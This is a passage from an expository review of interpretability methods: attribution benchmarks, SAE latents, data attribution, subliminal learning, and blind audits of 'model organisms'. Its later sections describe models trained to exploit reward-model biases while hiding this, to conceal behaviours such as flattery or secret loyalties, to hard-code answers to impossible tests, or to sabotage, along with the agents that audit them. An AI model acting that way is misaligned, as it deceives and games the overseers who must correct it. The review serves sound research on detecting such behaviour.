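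This changed the benchmark's results considerably. A good attribution method should do well whether researchers remove the most or the least important pixels first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, these two versions of the test ranked eight methods in unrelated orders (rank correlation −0.01), and one method came last in one version and first in the other. With the neighbour-based filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two versions. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which reduces the computation to about 1%. They call the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias.

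Recent work often follows them. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) treats leakage through the mask as a known problem and uses ROAD to compare attribution methods on three ImageNet classifiers. It also checks whether the highlighted pixels fall on the object, which can be done without removing any pixels. This second check can mislead when a classifier relies on the background, because an accurate map should then highlight the background.

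But filling the gaps doesn't solve every problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated for a workshop in 2026) shows that blurring attribution maps can improve their ROAR scores. Blurring uses no information about the model or the image, so it can't make a map more informative about the model. Yet one common blur lowered the retrained models' accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. With ROAD, it improved the score in 78 of 81.

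They trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds, a new model reached 62.0% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same size, accuracy fell to 5.3%. Removing scattered pixels leaves traces of the whole bird, while removing a rectangle can eliminate it completely. Blurring joins scattered pixels into larger patches and so destroys more information, regardless of which pixels the model used. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the masks explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

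Suppose a dataset has two features, each independently 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first. An attribution map selects one of the two, depending on the model. Removing the selected feature makes the label unpredictable only if that feature is the first. Maps that always select the first feature therefore get the best possible score, even though they contain no information about the model.

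This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels spread over the image. The two methods' advantage may therefore come partly from the shape of their masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but matched them once its maps were smoothed. In the same test, accuracy for Integrated Gradients didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

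Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Song and colleagues used only ResNets, although they list a 2025 study of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, among those that use ROAR. Carter and colleagues ran their search on one vision transformer and show that a small, apparently meaningless subset was also sufficient for it, but they did not retrain a transformer on such subsets. In principle, leakage through masks doesn't depend on the architecture, since any network that can detect the missing pixels could learn from them. The effect of blurring may differ more, particularly for text, where neighbouring words resemble each other much less than neighbouring pixels do.

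### What a new model can show about the first

A successful retraining experiment shows that the reduced dataset contains enough information to predict the labels. With good controls against leakage, it can also show that the information is in the selected features themselves. Both are useful facts about the data. If a few background pixels predict the class in both training and test images, a high test score can't show that a model recognises the object.

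Retraining is a much weaker guide to the first model, because a new model may learn something else from the same pixels. When Carter and colleagues tested their new ResNet18s on full images, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 20.9%. New ResNet18s trained on random pixels scored 26.1%. Carter and colleagues caution that full images are unfamiliar to these models and that the new models may not rely on the same features as the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the features are the same.

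To find out whether the first model depends on a feature, researchers still have to change that feature and observe the first model. They can use retraining to estimate how much of a drop in accuracy to attribute to unfamiliar inputs, as with the ImageNet photographs missing 90% of their pixels. But an accurate new model may use different information from the first one, and because features can be redundant, the first model may have used what researchers removed even if the score doesn't change.

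Retraining on reduced images also doesn't directly show what a network encodes, because these experiments measure only outputs. Two models could reach 95% accuracy on the same subsets with different representations. Training on data that contains a pattern doesn't necessarily strengthen the network's encoding of it, as Hermann and Lampinen found when shape and colour predicted the labels equally well.

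A retraining experiment would need a different design to test where an encoding came from. Researchers would remove one pattern, such as the link between rulers and cancer, and leave the rest of each training image intact. They would then train a new model from the same starting point as the first and run the same probe on both. If the ruler were much harder to decode from the new model, this would be evidence that the pattern had produced the encoding. They would also need to repeat the training with several random starts, since Carter and colleagues' two ResNet18s responded very differently to the same pixels despite training on identical data.

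## Comparing a description with the training corpus

Removing one pattern from the training data and retraining the model requires access to the data and a lot of computation. Researchers who have the data can first make comparisons that need less computation. They can test whether a description fits a unit across the whole training distribution, count how often the described pattern occurs, or estimate which training examples strengthened the unit.

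### Testing a description on the whole distribution

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic carried out a careful test of this kind in 2023, when SAEs for language models were new. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained SAEs on its activations. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in that script, so a few hundred random passages would have contained hardly any. The test covered 40 million tokens, too many for people to label. The researchers therefore wrote a formula, which they call a proxy, to recognise Arabic script automatically. It gives a string *s* the score

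log [*P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*)].

The ratio is how much more likely the string is in Arabic-script text than in the training data overall. By Bayes' rule, it equals *P*(Arabic script | *s*) / *P*(Arabic script), which is easy to estimate because Arabic letters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The researchers set *P*(Arabic script | *s*) to 1 if the string has only Arabic characters and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. With *P*(Arabic script) = 0.0013, the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, is about 6.6 for a purely Arabic string and about −16.4 for any other.

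They then tested separately for *specificity*, whether the text is in Arabic script when the latent is active, and *sensitivity*, whether the latent is active when the text is in Arabic script. Oikarinen and colleagues call these recall and precision, respectively. A label that is too broad or too narrow can still do well on one of the two.

Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active but only 0.13% of the training data, a ratio of about 620. The Arabic share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. The latent was therefore about 3,300 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other. These figures depend on the sample having the same mix of text as the training data. In a test set that was half Arabic, 99.97% of the tokens on which the latent was active would be Arabic, and its weak activations on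 other text would be easy to miss.

The latent missed some Arabic text. In a random set of examples, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", which means "the", but another latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Over the 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy was 0.74. Poor specificity and poor sensitivity both lower the correlation.

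An SAE learns only from activations, so a latent could reflect structure in the text that the model doesn't use. To rule this out, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and found a latent in it whose activations correlated with the first one's at 0.91. Looking at single neurons would not have revealed the pattern, because the neuron that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

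This is strong evidence of encoding and dependence. The evidence about origin is weaker, because both transformers were trained on Arabic text and the researchers did not train one without it. The random models that Heap and colleagues studied offer a partial comparison. Latents in those models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas this latent covers most of a script, which suggests that training grouped the tokens.

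The method works only for patterns that a formula can recognise, so the researchers chose examples of that kind. One can model DNA sequences as random strings of four letters, and a latent for these sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with its proxy. The researchers note that a simple proxy would be hard to define for text about fantasy games.

Later tests, such as those by Puri and colleagues, cover more concepts by having a language model judge which texts express them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues) compares how activations for different concepts are distributed in SAEs and in the models themselves, and scores how well the concepts separate. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs still isolate features incompletely and don't reliably give each latent a single meaning.

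### Counting facts in the pretraining data

If training data shape representations, a model should better represent patterns that appear more often in that data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", which link a subject to an object through a relation. They studied three models with public training data: OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile.

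The study measures how linearly a model handles each relation. Here *s* is the representation of the subject in a middle layer, and *o* is the final representation, from which the model predicts the object. Although many nonlinear steps lie between the two, for some relations the formula *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b* comes close for nearly every subject. The matrix *W* describes how *o* responds to small changes in *s*, averaged over eight examples and rescaled for each relation. The main score, *causality*, is the share of cases in which editing *s* based on this formula makes the model name another chosen object, such as the guitar instead of the trumpet. Unlike a probe, this score tests whether the model's answer depends on the linear structure.

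Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for roughly 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted every training sequence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. OLMo's developers published intermediate versions of the models and the order of the training data, so Merullo and colleagues could compare counts and causality at eight points in training.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. On average, causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. Even after only 41 billion tokens, relations with high enough co-occurrence counts were very likely to be linear.

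A model can also give correct answers about facts that it doesn't represent linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases, although stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training corpus. Causality for this relation was just 44%. An investigator who looked only for linear structure could wrongly conclude that the model had learned little about stars.

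These are correlations, because nobody retrained the model with different counts. Relations involving countries, for instance, are common in text but may also be easier to represent linearly for other reasons. Following one relation through training helps a little, since its causality rises with its count, but the model is also improving at many other things. Merullo and colleagues find it hard to separate growth in linear structure from growth in accuracy.

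Counting also can't separate features that always occur together. Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France, so a text that mentions Paris and France adds one to the count for each relation, whichever relation it is about. Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that co-occurrence is a good substitute for counting statements of a fact. That may be true on average, but for France the two counts are identical however much text is counted. Australia is more useful because its capital and largest city are different.

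The Arabic latent raises the same problem, since most text in Arabic script is also in the Arabic language. The latent was also active on Farsi and Urdu, which suggests that it responds to the script. Serbian allows a cleaner test for Cyrillic, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A program can convert one into the other exactly, so an investigator can change the script without changing the words.

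### Estimating a corpus that nobody has published

Most developers of large models don't release their training data, so investigators have to use other text. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists a latent from Google's Gemma 3 27B with the automatically generated label "arabic script and symbols". The examples on the latent's page come from 238,145 prompts in two collections of chatbot conversations. Even if the label fits every example, the examples can't show how common Arabic script was in Gemma's training data or how specific to it the latent would be there.

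Merullo and colleagues tried to predict how often a term occurs in the training data from a language model's representations. They trained one regression model on linearity scores such as causality and, for comparison, another on the language model's accuracy and the probability it gives to the correct answer. They tested both on relations left out of the regressions' training data, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number. The regression on linearity scores was correct about 70% of the time for objects, roughly 30 percentage points more often than the other regression, but was barely better than guessing the average for co-occurrences.

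In the more interesting test, Merullo and colleagues treated one language model's corpus as secret. They fitted the regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Predicted number | Tested on | Linearity scores | Probabilities and accuracy | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the object | GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
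| Occurrences of the object | OLMo | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Co-occurrences | GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Co-occurrences | OLMo | 68 | 60 | 67 |

Only the first row shows a clear advantage, because the uncertainty on most of these figures is around 10 percentage points. Individual predictions can also be far off. The regression estimated that Princess Diana's name appears 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data when the subject was her son Prince William, but 131 times when the subject was her son Prince Harry. The correct number is 27,094. The method can suggest that a topic was common in training, but it is much too imprecise to replace the corpus as evidence for a claim about origin.

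### Tracing one unit to training examples

A high count shows that a pattern was present in the corpus, but not that it affected the unit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates the effect with influence functions. Crabbé and van der Schaar used these functions to score training examples by their effect on a model's error. Chen and colleagues replace the error with a function *f* that measures what one unit does, and consider only that unit's own weights, *θ*.

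Suppose that *θ* minimises the average training loss and that a training example *z* then gets a little extra weight *ε*. The weights shift by some amount Δ*θ* to a new minimum, where all the forces on them must again cancel:

*H*Δ*θ* + *ε*∇*L*(*z*) = 0.

Here *H* is the curvature of the training loss, and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. Solving for Δ*θ* and multiplying by the gradient of *f* gives the change in *f*, which is *ε* times the influence score

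*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

We can check this with a single weight. Suppose the curvature is 2, the gradient of *f* is 3, and the gradient of the loss on *z* is −0.4. Increasing the weight then strengthens the unit and also reduces the loss on *z*. The score is *I*(*z*) = −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6, which is positive, meaning that learning from *z* strengthens the unit.

For a real unit, *H* has an entry for every pair of weights, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but they apply the formula while the unit is still forming. They test the scores by retraining rather than treating them as proof of an effect.

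Chen and colleagues' main example is the *induction head*. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. To measure this, they feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and calculate how much the head adds to the score of the correct continuation.

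The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original recipe. They scored every training sample from the period when the head forms (1,024,000 samples for the smallest model). They then repeated the training and found that the head formed later or less strongly when they blocked learning from the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, and sooner when they inserted extra copies of them. Blocking or inserting the same number of random samples made almost no difference. The results were similar for heads that attend to the previous token.

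Random samples are a weak control, because an induction head copies repeated text and almost any repetitive text might help it form. So Chen and colleagues also inserted text that matched the traced samples in token pairs and triples, entropy and domain. The traced samples still had the largest effect.

They also tested whether the structure of these samples mattered more than their content. A language model extracted patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs that generate artificial text with the same patterns. The table shows the induction score at the end of the period. This score measures how much attention the head pays to the correct earlier token.

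| Training data | 14M model | 31M model | 70M model | 160M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without artificial text | 0.432 | 0.472 | 0.304 | 0.508 |
| With artificial text | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 0.558 |
| Change | +12.3% | +10.8% | +15.8% | +9.8% |

Patterns traced in the 160M model itself raised that model's score by only 2.6%. Chen and colleagues take the success of the small model's patterns as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every size. It could also mean that the tracing works less well in larger models.

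The experiments show that the traced samples affect how quickly the head develops, but not that they are its only source. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores, and the head continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of all samples during the critical period. They conclude that the head's formation is a collective property of the training data. A short list of training examples can therefore affect how a unit develops and still omit most of what produced it.

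Reading the list for topics can also mislead. The highest-scoring samples included XML files, LaTeX documents, code, database rows and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. The head copies repeated patterns of any kind, but someone who saw mostly the XML and LaTeX might describe it as a markup detector. As with the difference unit, the correct description involves a relation between tokens.

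The samples traced from one unit can also influence other units. In the smallest model, samples that Chen and colleagues traced from one induction head had influence scores about ten times higher for the other induction heads than for most heads of other kinds, and adding or blocking these samples changed the other induction heads too. The method also ignores indirect effects. For instance, a photograph might teach an early layer to detect straight lines, which could make a ruler detector possible in a later layer without changing the detector's own weights. The photograph's influence score for the detector would then be too low.

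The retraining experiments covered only attention heads, in models with at most 160 million parameters. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and for a few SAE latents in the 70M model, Chen and colleagues inspected the traced samples but did not retrain. Samples for a latent that responds to mathematical notation did contain such notation, which is encouraging but doesn't show that training on them produced the latent.

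### Traits without a visible trace in the data

All of these checks need a pattern that someone can recognise in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A *teacher* model receives an instruction, for example that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
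2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. Researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A *student*, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
5. Researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen's default instructions, Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number sequences to raise the share of answers that mention a wolf from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The effect usually shrank or disappeared when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. One student trained under a ChatGPT instruction mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that instruction and in 0.9% under Qwen's.

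The trait also changes the student's representations. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a model that reads both text and images, but trained the students only on numbers. For a student whose teacher preferred cats, they took the direction from the average representation of other animals to that of cats and measured how far the representations of unrelated photographs had moved along it. These representations had moved towards the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 students. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.4% of the distance between the representations of pictures of the trait and those of pictures of alternatives.

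The teacher's numbers changed the representation, but a search of the training data for cats would find nothing, so there is no input feature to select. The trait itself is also easy to misdescribe. In this experiment, students whose teachers *hated* cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. These students had mainly acquired the topic, not the teacher's attitude to it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, report that students sometimes develop preferences for traits that are similar but not identical to the teacher's.

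A student could also encode a trait that an image generator's output depended on only slightly. Amjith and colleagues connected the students to a generator that processes its prompts through the language model. With the prompt "My favorite cute creature", a cat student increased the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points. Students with a colour trait represented photographs as closer to that colour, but the generator's use of the colour rose by only 0.6 points.

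### Whether teacher and student must share initial weights

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared initialisation, which means that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student have weights *θ* and the teacher *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about *Jδ*, where *J* records how the output changes with each weight. A gradient descent step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jδ*, and the overlap of this step with *δ* is

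*δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jδ* = ‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0.

Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its *J* is then different. The guarantee is also weak, since the overlap can be zero, and it can't be used to predict which traits will transfer.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait's effect on its answers. The directions are specific to each model. Adding OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated,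 which fits the view that the effect doesn't cross between models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it can cross. They trained many students under different settings and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student. The controls had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For the students that passed this test, the table also gives the median rise in that probability over their matched controls, in percentage points.

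| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The smaller percentages are still far above chance. With different initial weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary, though they make the effect much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so it may exaggerate the effect in practice. Tang and colleagues had to train two of the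 models themselves because published models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to have the same ones.

Tang and colleagues also disagree with Nief and colleagues about the kind of training required. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, and concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Amjith and colleagues still describe a shared base model as a requirement.

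Number frequencies carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then generated new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Training on these sequences kept 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models seems to lie more in the order. Even where frequencies carry the signal, a reader who saw that some numbers were slightly more or less common than usual would have no reason to think of elephants.

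The effect of the training data also depends on the model being trained. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for ordinary text. When the teacher had a strong preference, Pythia students from very early in pretraining acquired almost none of it, but later versions of the same students did acquire it. A full record of the training data would therefore not be enough to predict what a model encodes.

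A model's weights can show what it learned even when its training data don't. Amjith and colleagues took the change in each student's weights during training and calculated which words it made more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the generated images. The method requires the model's weights from before and after training, but none of the training data.

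## Blind audits of models whose training data are known

Amjith and colleagues knew which traits they had trained into their students when they examined the weights. In a blind audit, one group trains a model towards a chosen goal, and a second group, the auditors, examines the model to work out what it learned, without being told the goal. The first group then scores the auditors' answer against the training record. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a *model organism*.

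The design resembles the experiments with planted features in small networks, but it uses a working language model and gives the auditors no list of candidates. A model organism also usually starts as a copy of an existing model, so the original shows what the copy would have encoded without the extra training, a comparison that most claims about origin lack.

### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known case is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and reward models have systematic biases. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and to hide this. Anthropic later replicated the model and describes three stages of training. In the first, the model trains on synthetic documents about 52 reward-model biases, written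 as plain text rather than chat to imitate additional pretraining.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the teams found the objective by inspecting active SAE latents, but SAEs were only one of several techniques used in the audit.

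How much the audit supports the premise depends on how the teams reached their answer. An auditor might notice a latent labelled "biases of reward models" active in an ordinary chat. The label comes from the latent's activating inputs and matches something in the training record, so the premise would have led to a correct answer. But an auditor who searched the training documents for "reward model" could reach the same answer without learning anything about the representation. Since the winning teams had access to both the latents and the documents, we can't credit their success to the SAE latents alone.

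The same problem affects an automated version of the audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the challenge to an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. In one investigation, it used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the guess. Anthropic's *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, which used the open model Llama 3.3 70B, at least suggests that prompting isn't enough. Simple *black-box* methods, which use only prompts and answers, failed to uncover the objective.

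### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Auditors can sometimes identify a model's training data without giving the model any relevant input. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or keep a word secret in a guessing game. One was a student model from research on subliminal learning that had learned to prefer cats.

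Their method runs the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the original model and the tuned one. At each of the first five token positions, it calculates the average difference between their activations in the middle layer,

*δ* = average of (*r*_tuned(*x*) − *r*_original(*x*)).

It then translates *δ* into words in two ways. It inserts *δ* into a prompt that makes the model name a matching token, and it adds a multiple of *δ* to the tuned model's activations while that model answers unrelated questions. For the cat-loving student, the top tokens included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although its training data consisted only of numbers.

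Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent and had another language model grade the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details. An interaction here means sending one prompt to both models.

| Information given to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
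| Activation differences, no interactions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that the tuning left a trace of its subject in the activations, but it supports the premise only indirectly. The web text had nothing to do with cats or cakes, so no method could have found the subject by selecting features of those passages. The average difference is also the same vector for every input, so it can reveal what the training data were about but not whether a particular passage mentions a cat.

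Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by always making text about baking more likely. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activations along *δ* with the original model's. The three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also made the trace much weaker, even with only one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2. But the extra text also made the false facts harder for one of the models to learn.

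Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for normally trained models, and that tests on them may overstate how well interpretability methods work.

### The same trait from different training

Szablewski and colleagues tested this warning by planting the same trait in several ways. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food, or mention submarines when discussing the military. Within each group, they tried to match how often the models showed the trait, so that differences in readability would not just reflect differences in the trait's strength. Their most realistic method altered part of the original data from a late stage of the OLMo model's training, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards.

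In one test, Szablewski and colleagues used *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the realistic method, auditors who relied on an oracle identified the trait in 10.8% of cases on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models. The average was 16.3% for student models trained on the directly trained models' answers. These students had a different architecture from their teachers to avoid subliminal learning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual model organisms are readable partly because of the unnatural style of their training data, which a student doesn't inherit because it learns from the teacher's ordinary answers.

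Szablewski and colleagues did not confirm that unrelated data reliably hides a trait. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Minder and colleagues measured different readouts on models trained with synthetic documents, which may explain some of the disagreement. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because the SAEs produced so little valid signal.

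The training record and the behaviour are equally clear in all these cases, so an auditor's failure to find a trait in the activations is poor evidence that training did not put it there.

### Internal and behavioural tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and half from synthetic documents that describe it. All had further training not to disclose it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

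With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Automated versions of two other prompting techniques reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped on some models trained with documents, but they made the agent slightly worse on average on models trained more strongly not to confess. SAEs helped little with any type of model.

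SAEs clearly helped in one case, a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The chat-only agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE latents, the agent found it in 8 of 16, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government gave it ideas for what to ask. Automated prefilling, which supplies the start of the model's answer, succeeded in 15 of 16.

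In another case, a label was correct but insufficient. One model wrote code that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. One of its active latents was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This label identified the right subject, but it described a type of input and not what the model did with it. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

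Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the weak performance to the agent, which often used tools badly or followed false leads. Better auditors might therefore learn more from the same latents.

### Finding the fields that a decision uses

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the premise, because the rules planted in its models use named input features. Its 720 models are all based on Gemma-2-2B. Each takes ten fields as input, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no according to a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of them. An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool, and has to predict the model's answers to other inputs.

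The table shows results for models trained to give an answer without an explanation. The field score is F1, which measures how well the fields in the agent's proposed rule match those in the real one. *RelP* is a gradient-based attribution method, and the *logit lens* converts activations in the middle of the network directly into word scores.

| Tool output | Accuracy, two-field rules | Field score, two-field rules | Accuracy, four-field rules | Field score, four-field rules |
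|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 75.5 | 57.2 | 34.0 |
| Gradient | 87.7 | 83.7 | 58.6 | 48.3 |
| RelP | 90.4 | 90.2 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| SAE latents | 81.3 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 38.0 |
| Logit lens | 82.8 | 74.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 |

To find out why only the gradient-based methods helped consistently, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave the fields in the car-buying models. After accounting for a field's identity and value, whether the field belonged to the rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation in RelP scores, but only 2.3% in logit lens scores. Field identity explained 46.8% of the variation in logit lens scores. Scores based on SAE latents separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance.

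The logit lens and the SAE latents may pick up what a model encodes rather than what its decision depends on. A label such as "car colours" can correctly describe a latent and still mislead an auditor who takes it as a sign of what the model learned in fine-tuning. Attribution found many of the fields that the decision depended on, which supports the premise if it is read as a claim about dependence.

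Even then, finding the fields was not enough to recover the rule, because the agent also had to work out the thresholds and how the fields combined. With four-field rules, RelP raised the field score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6, to not much better than guessing.

Black-box questioning worked better than RelP when the models had been trained to explain their rules faithfully. Given the start of a model's explanation, the agent was 81.8% accurate on average, compared with 79.4% with RelP. When the models had been trained to give false explanations, its accuracy was 73.1%, slightly worse than with no explanation.

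Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran audits closer to a medical setting. They trained models to favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tested helped auditors find the racial bias. One of them, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, made the auditor's description of the age bias worse. In one pair of models with the racial bias, the activation readouts for both models contained words for "Asian", but only one readout also contained "minimal" and "minimizing". The word "Asian" alone is weak evidence of the bias, because the question states the patient's ethnicity.

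### Whether the results carry over to ordinary training

Auditors in most of these studies know that there is something to find, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model does not. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models among five. A person working with an automated agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the harmless ones. Including harmless models is a useful check on false alarms, but two is very few, and the sabotage models were not trained to conceal their behaviour.

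Auditors may also lack a suitable model for comparison. Minder and colleagues could subtract the original model's activations because they knew which model the tuning started from. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results from the same kind of comparison, and point out that many real models have no natural reference model. A trait from early pretraining would be especially difficult to find this way, since the only version of the model without it might be nearly untrained. The activation difference would then contain almost everything the model had learned.

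Ordinary training data are also much more varied. A model organism's extra data usually concern one trait, so an auditor who finds an unusual pattern has probably found the right one. In an ordinary model, the same pattern could come from many sources, and the auditor has no short training record to check the answer against.

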